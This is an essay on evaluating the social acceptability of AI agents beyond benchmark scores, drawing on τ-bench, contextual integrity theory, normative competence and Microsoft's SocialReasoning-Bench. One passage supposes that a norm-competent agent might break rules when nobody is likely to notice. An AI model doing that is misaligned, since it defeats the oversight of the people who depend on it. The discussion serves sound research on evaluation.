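# The social acceptability of AI agents: evaluation beyond benchmark performance

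## What it means for an AI agent to be socially acceptable

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on the world. For example, an agent can move a dental appointment instead of only explaining how to do it, as a chatbot would. An agent's actions are subject to laws that predate the software, and they affect other people, who have their own plans and sense of what is proper. An agent is socially acceptable in a given setting if its use there deserves acceptance, given reasons that the people affected could weigh.

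Experts have not agreed on a single definition of an agent. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, most definitions include some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal that a user sets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria to select the 30 agents it catalogues. It requires autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals (in practice, at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), direct interaction with an environment, and generality across tasks. The generality requirement would exclude many agents that companies might run, such as one that only handles bookings, so it is better treated as a rule for the catalogue than as part of the definition of an agent.

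In an AI agent, a language model receives standing instructions, a request, and a list of tools, which are programs that can search a database, send a message or make a payment. The model writes out a next step, the surrounding software runs the tool named in that step and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent that can only read a calendar has a smaller action-space than one that can also write to it. Autonomy is how freely the agent can decide how to reach its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a human must approve a step.

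### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. *τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used benchmark for customer service. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and uses tools to read and change records in the company's database, following a written policy. A script hidden from the agent specifies the customer's identity, goals and preferences. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that annotators marked as correct, and checks that the agent's messages included anything the customer needed to be told, such as a price. The comparison requires no judgement because the script leaves only one outcome that the policy permits.

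The final score is an average over attempts. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing the methods that grade agents, draws on the 115 retail tasks in the benchmark's test set, so each task counts for a little under one percentage point. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), an agent with automatically tuned prompts succeeded on 91% of retail tasks and 83% of airline tasks, gains of 17 and 18 points. Such scores indicate whether an agent can follow a policy and leave the right record.

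### One agent in two places

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reschedules bookings and completes 95% of the tasks on a benchmark of this type, slightly above the two figures just given. A parcel firm buys it to move delivery slots, and a medical clinic buys it to move appointments. In both places, the agent reads a message, looks up the booking, finds a free time that the written rules allow, changes the record and sends a confirmation.

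The software company is the agent's developer. The parcel firm and the clinic are deployers, organisations that put an agent to use in a particular setting. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. When someone runs a personal assistant on their own laptop, they are the principal, deployer and user. At the clinic, the deployer and the user are different parties. The agent acts for the clinic and under its rules, but a patient who asks to come on Thursday instead also has some claim to be the agent's principal. The clinic's interest in full appointment lists can conflict with the patient's interest in a short wait.

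Third parties are people the agent affects who are neither its principal nor its deployer, such as the patient next on the waiting list or the neighbour who ends up holding the parcel. IMDA advises organisations that deploy agents to specify in their supplier contracts what each side is responsible for, including security and data protection. Third parties have no such contract, and often nobody tells them that an agent is involved. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index do not by default tell users or third parties that they are AI.

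### Five questions that sound like one

Someone who asks whether the clinic's agent "works" may be asking whether it can do the task, whether people use it, whether they approve of it, whether the law allows it, or whether people ought to accept it. These five questions are easy to confuse because they often have the same answer.

A person can think an agent did a task well and still object to how it acted. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five everyday tasks and rated it on seven five-point items after each one. Trust fell most sharply, to a mean of 3.10, when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. That task also drew the strongest wish that the agent ask before acting, at 4.65. Checking which file to submit for a grade carried higher stakes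 but did not have the same effect, apparently because the students could verify the answer. Students objected that the agent had acted without showing them first, even where they rated the output a success, a complaint the researchers call "delegation regret". The study shows that this happens but not how common it is, since it covered only 20 students from one department, working with a test email account.

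Use is also a poor guide to approval. A patient may use a clinic's agent because the clinic has closed its phone line. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reports that nearly half of the software developers who responded to a Stack Overflow survey use agents or plan to. It also reports developers' concerns about security, privacy and accuracy, and warns against treating adoption as evidence of maturity.

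Lawfulness and social acceptability have different standards, and different people judge them. A law may permit something that most people resent or forbid something they would happily use, and a technology can spread before any legislature has considered it. The fact that something is legal is also not a moral argument for it, although the reasons behind the law often provide one.

### The technology acceptance model

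The best-known research on why people take up a technology is almost entirely about use. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed that whether people use a computer system depends fundamentally on whether they believe it is useful to them and easy to use. Davis wrote six questionnaire items for each belief and tested them in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with self-reported current use and 0.85 with self-predicted future use. For perceived ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Regressions suggested that ease may matter mainly because an easy program seems more useful. Because users supplied both the belief ratings and the usage figures, some of the correlation may only reflect people answering all the questions in the same mood.

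This became the technology acceptance model, and later versions added the user's surroundings and the influence of other people. It is a sensible way to forecast whether office staff will adopt a new program, but it is limited when a system affects people who never chose to use it. In the clinic example, it would include the views of the patient who is rescheduling but miss those of the patient on the waiting list, who doesn't use the agent. It also has no way to record the objection that something useful and easy to use is wrong. An agent that won its user the best slot by inventing an emergency could score very high on both usefulness and ease of use. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) starts from the model's narrow focus on these two measures and proposes a framework that instead predicts people's verdicts from their moral judgements.

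### Acceptance and acceptability

Predicting a verdict does not show whether it is right. Philosophers of technology address this by distinguishing social acceptance from ethical acceptability. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts, or merely tolerates, a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the technology that takes account of the moral issues its introduction raises. A survey or usage log can establish that people accept a technology, but judging it ethically acceptable requires an argument.

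The words are not used this way everywhere [fields differ], and the differences matter to anyone reading survey results.

*Making sense of acceptance and acceptability* (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024) reviews widely cited work on energy technologies. It finds that innovation researchers tend to use "acceptance" for the actual use of a technology and "acceptability" for a favourable attitude towards using it, while many empirical papers use the two terms interchangeably. A headline about an AI agent's "acceptability" may therefore be based only on what respondents liked.

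A community can accept something that is not acceptable. Taebi gives an example from Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, in which a company asked local communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. The company had not told them that the facility would enrich uranium, which carries radiological risks, and it never presented a quantitative assessment of those risks. It also consulted communities farther away instead of those closest to the proposed sites. The communities that nominated sites did accept the facility, but their acceptance could not justify a risk that the company had not described to the people who would bear it.

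Clear examples of technology that is acceptable but not accepted are harder to find, because opposition is often a sign that something is wrong. Wind parks come closest. Taebi cites Walker's examples of local communities that opposed wind parks while the broader public endorsed the technology. Such a park would be acceptable but not accepted if the planners had shared the burdens fairly, heard the residents properly and answered their objections, and the remaining opposition rested on a mistaken belief about the turbines. If any of these conditions were not met, the residents might be right to oppose the park.

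The fact that people accept a technology does not imply that they ought to accept it. That conclusion needs a moral premise, for instance that informed and voluntary consent makes a risk permissible. Even if that premise is right, we cannot tell from the number of users whether their consent was informed or voluntary. Conversely, people may not want a technology even if there is a sound argument that it is fair. Better consultation narrows the gap between what people accept and what they ought to accept, but *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, which examines three projects that introduced the reuse of waste water for drinking, concludes that even an ideal participation strategy cannot ensure ethical acceptability.

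Public opinion is still relevant to the ethics. Taebi argues that people have a moral right to know about the risks others impose on them and to have a say in them, that a democracy should respect people's differing values, and that those who live with a technology know things about it that experts do not. The right to a say does not give each person a veto, because no large project could go ahead if any one person could block it.

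### Bringing the two together

Taebi proposes joining them through wide reflective equilibrium, a method that the political philosopher John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. It works on three levels: people's considered judgements about particular cases, the principles that guide practice, and general moral theories. One starts with a judgement, looks for a principle that would explain it, and tests that principle against other cases and against theory. Where they clash, one revises the judgement, the principle or the theory, and repeats the process until the levels support one another. *Reflective Equilibrium*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the method, points out that new considerations can always reopen the result.

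Taebi places acceptance at the level of judgements and acceptability at the level of theory, and looks for principles between them that fit both. For Ibo van de Poel, whose work Taebi builds on, acceptance takes people's judgements as given and fits principles to them, while acceptability also requires criticising those judgements. A finding of acceptability in van de Poel's sense therefore already includes public opinion that has been critically examined, whereas a philosopher can reach one in Taebi's sense without asking anybody. Taebi faults much of the ethical literature for leaving people's opinions out in this way.

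Taebi's test case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. Theory gives reasons both for and against sharing. A shared site offers a wider choice of stable geology and leaves fewer dangerous places for later generations, but one country must take another's waste, and a poor country may agree only because it needs the money. The middle level already includes principles from national waste policy, such as openness and early participation. The task is to find out whether these principles also apply internationally and whether people in all the countries could endorse them. Taebi suggests asking everyone to answer as if their own country were the host.

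The method assumes that participants are willing to reflect and to give weight to others' convictions. Taebi grants that there may be no consensus, in which case the method can at least expose the reasons for the disagreement. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* similarly argues, from bioethics, that policy can neither follow the strongest public intuitions nor ignore them.

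For the rescheduling agent, the judgements at the bottom level would come from patients, parcel customers, staff and the people on the waiting list. They could disagree about many things, including what happens in the 5% of tasks that fail, who notices, whether the person affected can undo the change or knows that software made it, and whether someone who struggles to type can still reach a human. The clinic also has to ask what the agent may read in a medical record, and whether moving an appointment is ever a medical decision. It hardly seems to be one for a routine check, but it might be for a follow-up after an abnormal scan.

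IMDA recommends human approval for final decisions in high-risk domains such as healthcare and for irreversible actions, which it says include sending communications. Read literally, that covers every confirmation message the parcel firm's agent sends, although IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. A general rule like this still leaves someone to decide which of the two deployments needs human approval, and for which bookings.

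## Why a benchmark score does not settle acceptability

The rescheduling agent has the same 95% score at the parcel firm and at the clinic, although the two have different reasons to worry about it. The theoretical case against relying on the score has four steps:

1. Whether an agent does harm or good depends on who uses it and where.
2. The norms that people expect others to follow differ between settings.
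3. A benchmark holds one setting constant and tests the agent only there.
4. A benchmark score therefore cannot, by itself, show that the agent is acceptable in another setting.

A benchmark score is useful evidence of acceptability, even though it does not settle the question by itself. If a test shows that an agent puts one appointment in five on the wrong day, a clinic can reject it without studying anyone's customs. A high score is also informative if the clinic has good reason, independent of the score, to think that its patients, staff and rules resemble those in the test.

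### Harm depends on people and places

Engineers who worked with hazardous materials traditionally assessed how each component could fail and treated the sum of these assessments as a safety evaluation of the whole system. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue that this method does not suit systems in which people and software interact freely. They propose evaluating generative AI at three layers, each of which adds context.

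The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or see its output, and the systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy, society and natural environment around it. In the case of misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model makes factual errors. Whether anyone believes the errors depends on who is reading and on whether the application labels its output as synthetic, so evaluators have to study people as well. Wider damage to public knowledge depends partly on whether the society has institutions that check facts.

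At the clinic, the benchmark belongs to the capability layer because it tests whether the agent changes the right record. Evaluators at the human interaction layer might check whether patients with poor eyesight can use the agent, or whether receptionists stop checking its work. At the systemic layer, they might find that people who answer messages quickly get the early appointments while everyone else waits longer. That effect could be too small to notice in any one conversation but obvious in a year of waiting times.

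Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety evaluations of generative AI known to them and their reviewers by 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer. The number of tests was a poor guide to coverage. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation, and few looked at traits such as age, disability or religion. The survey predates most of today's agents, so it doesn't show what evaluators do now.

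Weidinger and colleagues' framework is mainly about harm, which is only part of acceptability. A jokey reminder to a bereaved patient may do little measurable damage, but the patient could still reasonably object to it. Weidinger and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators always judge their results against some baseline, such as "fair" or "safe enough". Adding layers of evaluation gives evaluators more to judge but does not provide that baseline.

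### The same information in two settings

One possible baseline is the norms of the setting. The most developed account of this kind is the theory of contextual integrity, which concerns privacy. The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of social life have their own standards of justice. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its context, such as health care, education or friendship.

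*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's agent for an earlier appointment because a scan has found a lump, and the agent forwards this in confidence to the radiologist. The subject is the patient, the sender the agent acting for the clinic, the recipient a doctor, the type of information a scan result and the transmission principle confidentiality. This flow is proper, and the patient would probably complain if it didn't happen.

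Now suppose the agent can also write to the patient's work calendar, and it enters the reason for the appointment where the patient's manager can read it. The subject, sender and information are the same, but the recipient is now an employer and the transmission principle has changed. Nissenbaum writes that health professionals should keep patient information from prospective employers and advertisers, among others. A filter that only marked scan results as "sensitive" would either block both messages or allow both.

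Agents make such mistakes easier because they carry information between settings. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls it "contextual migration" when an AI system's memory moves information it legitimately holds in one context into another with different norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may turn a single instruction into actions across several services, which can make the relevant contexts hard to identify in advance. The patient who said "move my appointment and clear my morning" gave one instruction that involved both a hospital and an employer.

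### How people work out what a situation calls for

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) extends the point from information to conduct in general. It starts from March and Olsen's "logic of appropriateness", in which people act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The answers depend on the situation, the person's role and identity, and the culture.

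In a story from the philosopher Peter Railton, Martha is stranded overnight in Dallas, phones an old college friend and stays at the friend's house. In the morning she helps herself to food from the refrigerator, but it doesn't occur to her to read the diaries on the bedroom shelf. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where another college friend lives, she would have hesitated even to call. She would like to see that friend just as much, but she doesn't know whether an unexpected call would be welcome there, or whether her friend would feel obliged to entertain her.

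In this theory, sanctions are expressions of social approval or disapproval, and a norm exists where a community has a general, conventional pattern of sanctioning some behaviour. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise violations of an implicit norm even though nobody can state it as a precise rule. A benchmark's written policy can therefore miss implicit norms, because it contains only what its authors managed to put into words.

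Leibo and colleagues turn the three questions into a procedure for simulating a person. A language model answers each question in turn, with relevant memories added to its instructions, and the last answer becomes the action. They suggest that human brains also work by completing patterns, and defend this as a useful model instead of a description of how people really are. The claim about brains is speculative, but the argument about benchmarks depends only on the observation that standards vary, which the Dallas story supports.

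Leibo and colleagues conclude that a single standard of appropriateness for all AI applications would be counterproductive. They imagine a phone with a tech support app and a comedy-writing app that both run on the same language model. A joke that suits the comedy app would be out of place in the tech support app, and users accept one set of norms over another when they choose which app to open. Because the model has the same capabilities in both apps, a capability score would not show where the joke is appropriate.

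### Activities that share a place

*Towards a Better Understanding of Social Acceptability* (Uhde and Hassenzahl, 2021) gives a larger role to bystanders, who have not chosen any app. It treats a social context as a set of practices going on in the same place, and acceptability as whether those practices are compatible. An agent that reads its confirmations aloud suits someone driving alone, but in the clinic's waiting room it interrupts people who are reading and tells them about a stranger's appointment.

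On this account, neither the agent nor its user, considered alone, needs to have done anything wrong, and the remedy may have nothing to do with the agent's success rate. The clinic could switch the agent to text or put it in a separate room. The account is weaker for people affected from a distance. The next patient on the waiting list may be at home, doing nothing that conflicts with anyone's use of the agent, and still have good reason to complain.

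Nissenbaum, by contrast, warns against thinking of contexts as places. For her, the purposes and values of health care make it a distinct context, and its norms still apply when the patient talks to the clinic from a bus. An evaluator following Uhde and Hassenzahl would watch what people do around the agent, while one following Nissenbaum would trace where information goes and ask what the institution is for. An evaluator at the clinic has reason to do both, since the agent can make different mistakes in the waiting room than with the work calendar.

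### What a fixed test gives up

τ-bench's designers had to fix the customer, the request and the rules in advance so that each task would have a single permitted outcome. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) explains that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because human activity is flexible and nuanced, while computer systems need formal descriptions that leave much of it out. The paper takes the term "socio-technical gap" from Mark Ackerman, who used it for the divide between what people need from a technology where they use it and what the technology can do.

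Liao and Xiao argue that an evaluation is always a proxy for people's needs, and they judge proxies on two dimensions. "Context realism" is how closely the test resembles the situation of use, and "human requirement realism" is how well its measure captures what people require. τ-bench has some context realism, since its agents use tools and follow a policy much as a shop's agent would. Its human requirement realism is lower, because a correct database is only part of what a customer wants.

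More realistic evaluations usually cost more. Liao and Xiao describe a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim for evaluating explanations of AI systems, which ranges from people doing real tasks in the actual application, through people doing simplified tasks, to formal measures that involve no people. The formal measures are the cheapest and the least realistic. Realism can also make it harder to measure precisely and to find results that hold elsewhere. A trial at one clinic could therefore reveal a lot about that clinic but be a poor basis for comparing twenty agents. Benchmarks are good for comparison because their setting is fixed, so they are worth using early in development, when the aim is to discard weak systems cheaply.

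### Whether agents can learn norms or institutions must supply them

If norms vary this much, a developer might try to build an agent that learns them in each new setting. Such an agent would need what Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and her co-authors call "normative competence", the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust its future actions accordingly. In their formal definition, a normative environment consists of a classification of each action in each state as permissible or not, a scheme of sanctions by which others respond to violations, and the pattern of behaviour that results. An agent is competent to within ε over a range of environments if it does at most ε worse than an agent that already knew the rules.

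The definition covers a range of environments, so a test with one written policy cannot measure competence in this sense, even if the agent gets a perfect score. Also, if an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it and being punished, ε cannot fall below a certain level, and somebody has to suffer the violation. That may be tolerable when a parcel agent learns that customers dislike messages at seven in the morning, but it is much less so when a clinic's agent learns that it should not have told an employer about a scan.

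An agent could also score well on competence but badly on compliance. A competent agent predicts what others will punish, so it might still break a rule when nobody is likely to notice. Hadfield and her co-authors measure compliance separately, by counting how many more punishable actions an agent takes than it would if it followed the community's settled pattern of behavior.

Hadfield and her co-authors doubt that learning is enough. They describe an agent that selects suppliers for a large retailer and sees a message from a local elected official, who wants the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's instructions cover price, quality and reliability, and nobody could have written instructions for every case like this. When human contracts have such gaps, people rely on outside norms and laws. Those have gaps too, which courts and other institutions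 fill with rulings. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore propose institutions that agents can consult. A trade association might convene a panel to write a specification, produce examples of acceptable conduct and answer agents' questions as they arise, referring them to a human jury if necessary.

Leibo and colleagues emphasize learning more. They point out that current language models already have much common sense, such as knowing that a stray phone is more likely than a sweet wrapper to belong to somebody. They would let communities adjust this common sense by approving or disapproving of what an agent does, while companies and governments set wider limits. The two groups therefore disagree partly about emphasis, since neither thinks a developer can build in every norm in advance.

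An agent can learn what is acceptable where a community already has a stable pattern of approval, but new and disputed cases lack such a pattern. Suppose a clinic's patients disagree about whether an agent may release the appointment of someone who hasn't replied for two days. The agent can predict who will complain, but no prediction settles which side should prevail, so the clinic needs a decision from someone with the authority to make it. Formal rules from an institution work poorly for matters such as tone, where people know what is right without being able to state the rule. The most plausible division is to leave such matters to learning and give disputed or high-stakes questions to an institution.

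*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency is something people attribute to others in a social and legal setting, so it makes no sense to measure how much of it a model has. The paper also warns that calling a system an agent can move blame from its developers onto the software. One can take this warning seriously without accepting the whole theory. A test can measure how many steps software takes without human approval, whatever anyone calls the software, but no test can decide who should answer for those steps, because that is a social question.

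### Could benchmarks include the norms?

Someone might object that these problems only show that the tests are badly designed, and that researchers can write norms into a benchmark. Some already have. *Capable but Careless* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark that scores whether an agent discloses only what is appropriate in each scenario.

This is an improvement, but it leaves open whose norms the benchmark contains. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) finds that attempts to put contextual integrity into practice tend to encode fixed norms, which researchers take from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or their own judgement. Laws do not always match the norms people live by, and a survey of users' preferences may miss interests that people share as a group. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes the early formal version by Barth and colleagues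 as taking the norm as an input from legislation. A test of this type can show that an agent follows the test's norm, but not whether the clinic's patients share it.

People may not agree on what is acceptable. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites research showing that people often disagree about what violates privacy, depending on their experiences and preferences. Norms can also change after a benchmark is released. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority had grown to about 25% of the group.

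The objection does refute the stronger claim that no test could ever bear on acceptability. A clinic could ask its own patients and staff what they expect, write test scenarios from their answers and revise them every year. A good result would be strong evidence that an agent is acceptable at that clinic. But benchmarks attract software companies because one score serves every customer, and the clinic's test would lose that advantage.

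### Is context too vague to measure?

The next objection is that "context" can mean anything, so evaluators who appeal to it will find whatever they want. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, makes a version of this objection to Nissenbaum's theory, which compares a new technology with a familiar context. Nissenbaum has compared a search engine to a library, whose users are doing research. Diamantis replies that Google could say its users are more like consumers, or like a product it offers to advertisers. Website owners and advertisers would describe the context in other ways, and a neutral judge would have no way to choose among the descriptions. The same dispute could arise over the clinic's agent, because its vendor might call appointment booking customer service while a doctor calls it part of health care.

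Researchers can answer part of the objection well, because they can specify and vary parts of the context. Nissenbaum cites two large studies in which respondents judged short descriptions of situations that varied systematically. The respondents were sensitive to all five parameters of an information flow, and descriptions that left some out were open to different interpretations. In *Simulating Social Acceptability With Agent-based Modeling* (2021), Uhde and Hassenzahl propose computer simulations of social situations, in which they break each practice down into materials, competences and meanings. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions about people, but the modeller has to state them. Liao and Xiao make the more modest proposal of using partial measures and being open about what each one omits.

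These methods reduce vagueness but don't resolve Diamantis's dispute, since two parties can specify every parameter and still disagree about whether a booking belongs to medicine or to customer service. That disagreement is a serious problem for a judge who needs a single rule for many cases, but less serious for a clinic that can consider both descriptions and check whether they lead to different decisions. Vagueness also makes the benchmark score harder to apply, because if nobody can say what the context of a deployment is, nobody can say that the benchmark's setting matches it.

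### When the norms are unjust

The most troubling objection is that social approval can entrench injustice, so an agent that fits in perfectly may do wrong. Leibo and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing research by Babcock and colleagues showing that women more often than men volunteer for, are asked to do and agree to do necessary but unrewarding tasks. An office assistant that learned this pattern would keep giving those tasks to women. Slavery, too, involved conduct that people at the time considered appropriate.

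Diamantis adds that the process can favour whoever has more money and patience. Companies can bring back a forbidden data practice in a modified form, and a practice that survives a court challenge can become normal. A theory based on existing norms then offers little basis for objecting to it. He also cites McDonald and Forte, who argue that norm-based analyses can overlook vulnerable people's particular privacy concerns.

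The argument against relying on benchmark scores requires only that norms are relevant to acceptability, so it holds even if some norms are bad. Treating conformity to norms as sufficient would confuse acceptance with acceptability. Nissenbaum's theory includes a step for criticising norms, in which an evaluator asks whose interests a flow of information serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it promotes the purposes of its context. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms because they may represent a settled compromise, and she hopes the evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention" where they do not.

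Diamantis replies that such a list of values has no ranking, so a judge can defend almost any result. He is right that the list yields no formula, and the presumption in favour of established norms is weak when the people a norm disadvantages had no part in making it. But leaving the values out would mean accepting whatever norms happen to exist. Evaluators can at least reduce the danger by consulting the people a norm disadvantages and by giving reasons that others can challenge.

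Suppose the clinic's receptionists have always given cancelled slots to the patients who telephone most often. The agent learns this custom from past bookings, and hardly anyone complains, since the patients who benefit are the ones most likely to call. The agent is behaving well by the standard of local approval, and it could also score 95% on a benchmark whose written policy allows any free slot. But the custom gives early appointments to persistent callers ahead of sicker patients, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a clinic.

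## What agent benchmarks measure, and tests of conduct towards people

Most published evaluations of AI agents measure whether an agent completes a task, how long it takes and what it costs. A smaller number of tests put the agent into a simulated conversation and score how well it serves the person it represents, keeps to a company's rules or guards private information. These tests come closer to measuring acceptability than a success rate does, but each depends on a standard of good conduct that its designers chose.

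### What evaluators choose to measure

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, screened 138 papers on agent evaluation from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84. They recorded which kinds of measure each paper used: technical (such as success rate or response time), human-centred (such as users' trust or workload), safety, and economic impact. They report that 83% of the papers had a technical measure, 30% had a human-centred one and 15% had both. Only 5% followed an agent over time.

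The review also compares academic papers with industry ones, and here the figures conflict.

| Type of measure | All papers | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 83% | 96% | 87% |
| Human-centred | 30% | 34% | 57% |
| Economic | 30% | 14% | 39% |

If every paper is either academic or industrial, each total must lie between the two subgroup figures. The economic total does, but the technical and human-centred totals are lower than both of their subgroup figures. The 15% figure is even more doubtful, because if 96% of academic papers have technical measures and 34% have human-centred ones, at least 30% must have both. By the same arithmetic, at least 44% of industry papers must have both.

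The appendix text does not explain this, but it describes a chart with two kinds of percentage, one out of all the papers examined and the other out of those that met quality thresholds. The totals and subgroups may therefore have different denominators, but this is only a guess, and the main text ties the 83% to the 84 papers. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but technical measures are far more common than human-centred ones in every column.

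The 30% probably overstates how often people take part in an evaluation. A paper counted as human-centred if the reviewers answered yes to any one of three questions, and a language model's estimate of user satisfaction was enough to qualify. The category also mainly covers users. A paper could include all four types of measure without its researchers consulting a third party, such as the next patient on the clinic's waiting list.

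Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose scoring agents on four axes instead, and support this with cases from hospitals, finance and retail in which systems disappointed after launch. The cases are weaker evidence than the review because several concern chatbots or diagnostic tools rather than agents, and for some, such as McDonald's drive-through ordering system, the paper gives no benchmark score to compare with the failure.

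### What developers disclose

The latest AI Agent Index, from 2025, records what the developers of 30 agents had made public by 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmark results for nine of the agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about testing by outsiders for 23, though companies may test more than they publish. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's conduct also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

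The index records only what companies disclose, so a company with a blank entry may still have tested its agent thoroughly in private. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A clinic choosing an agent would also have to rely largely on what companies disclose. It would probably look at products built for businesses, the category with the highest share of empty safety fields in the index (66%). The vendors of these products mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. The clinic might learn from their documents that its records are encrypted, but it would learn little about how the agent treats patients.

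### How a simulated test works

A test of conduct needs someone for the agent to deal with, but tests with real people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Evaluators therefore use a second language model to play the person, as τ-bench does for its customers. Each side has information the other lacks, and the two exchange messages until they finish or reach a limit. A program or another language model then scores the result against the evaluators' standard.

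Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* uses this design to test whether an agent acts in its user's interest. In one half, the agent manages a user's calendar and receives a meeting request from another agent. In the other half, it buys a product from a seller's agent. Microsoft compares the agent to lawyers and estate agents, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality.

In the calendar tasks, the agent receives a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user values each time slot. The other person's scores are the inverse, so the slot that suits the user best suits the other person worst. Every task has at least three slots that are free on both calendars, and the other agent always opens by requesting a slot that is not free on both. In the marketplace, the buyer and the seller each have a secret limit, and the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's.

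The first of the two scores is outcome optimality, the share of the available value that the agent captured for its user. Among the outcomes that both sides could accept, the best for the user scores 1 and the best for the other side scores 0. If the agent represents a buyer who would pay up to $100, and the seller would accept as little as $60, a price of $60 scores 1, $90 scores 0.25 and $100 scores 0.

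An agent can get a good outcome by luck, for example by accepting a first offer that happens to be generous. The second score, due diligence, is meant to detect this. At each decision, a program works out what a competent advocate would do, such as checking the calendar first, opening with the user's favourite slot and conceding only after better options have run out. Due diligence is the proportion of decisions in which the agent did the same.

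In one episode, GPT-4.1 proposed its user's favourite slot, refused a time that clashed with another meeting, and then held out for the second-best slot. Microsoft classes this as "robust", which requires at least 0.5 for both the outcome and due diligence. If the three free slots were worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the user, the second-best would score (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.57. If the agent made four decisions and three matched the competent advocate's, its due diligence would be 0.75. In another episode, the same model accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked its user.

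### What the bargaining scores show

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against the same opponent, another copy of Gemini 3 Flash. All four completed nearly every task, but in the marketplace they gave away almost all the available value. GPT-4.1 was "negligent" in 95% of the marketplace tasks, scoring below 0.5 on both measures. The other three were "ineffective" in about 90%, meaning they negotiated diligently but still got a poor price.

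The models did better on calendar tasks. Every model was robust in more than half of them, with GPT-4.1 at 63% and Gemini 3 Flash at 90%. Microsoft also reports that calendar outcomes were below the midpoint on average. If Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 in 90% of tasks, though, its average under the same conditions was at least 0.45, so any shortfall was small.

Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped some of them. It raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these results are better evidence that there is a gap between finishing a task and doing it well than of the gap's current size.

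Whether a high score amounts to good conduct depends on which side's interests one considers. The two sides have opposite preferences, so whatever one gains the other loses, and their outcome scores always add up to 1. If everybody used equally able agents, the average score would be 0.5 however good the agents became. If the clinic's agent acted for the clinic and scored a perfect 1, each patient would get the available slot that suited them worst.

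*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models to bargain harder, using Microsoft's two settings among others. According to the paper, models hurt their principals by disclosing information too early, accommodating the other side too much and preferring agreement even on bad terms. The person on the other side may well regard the last two habits as good manners. Microsoft acknowledges part of this problem, noting that bargaining hard over a meeting with a senior executive could damage a relationship worth more than the time slot.

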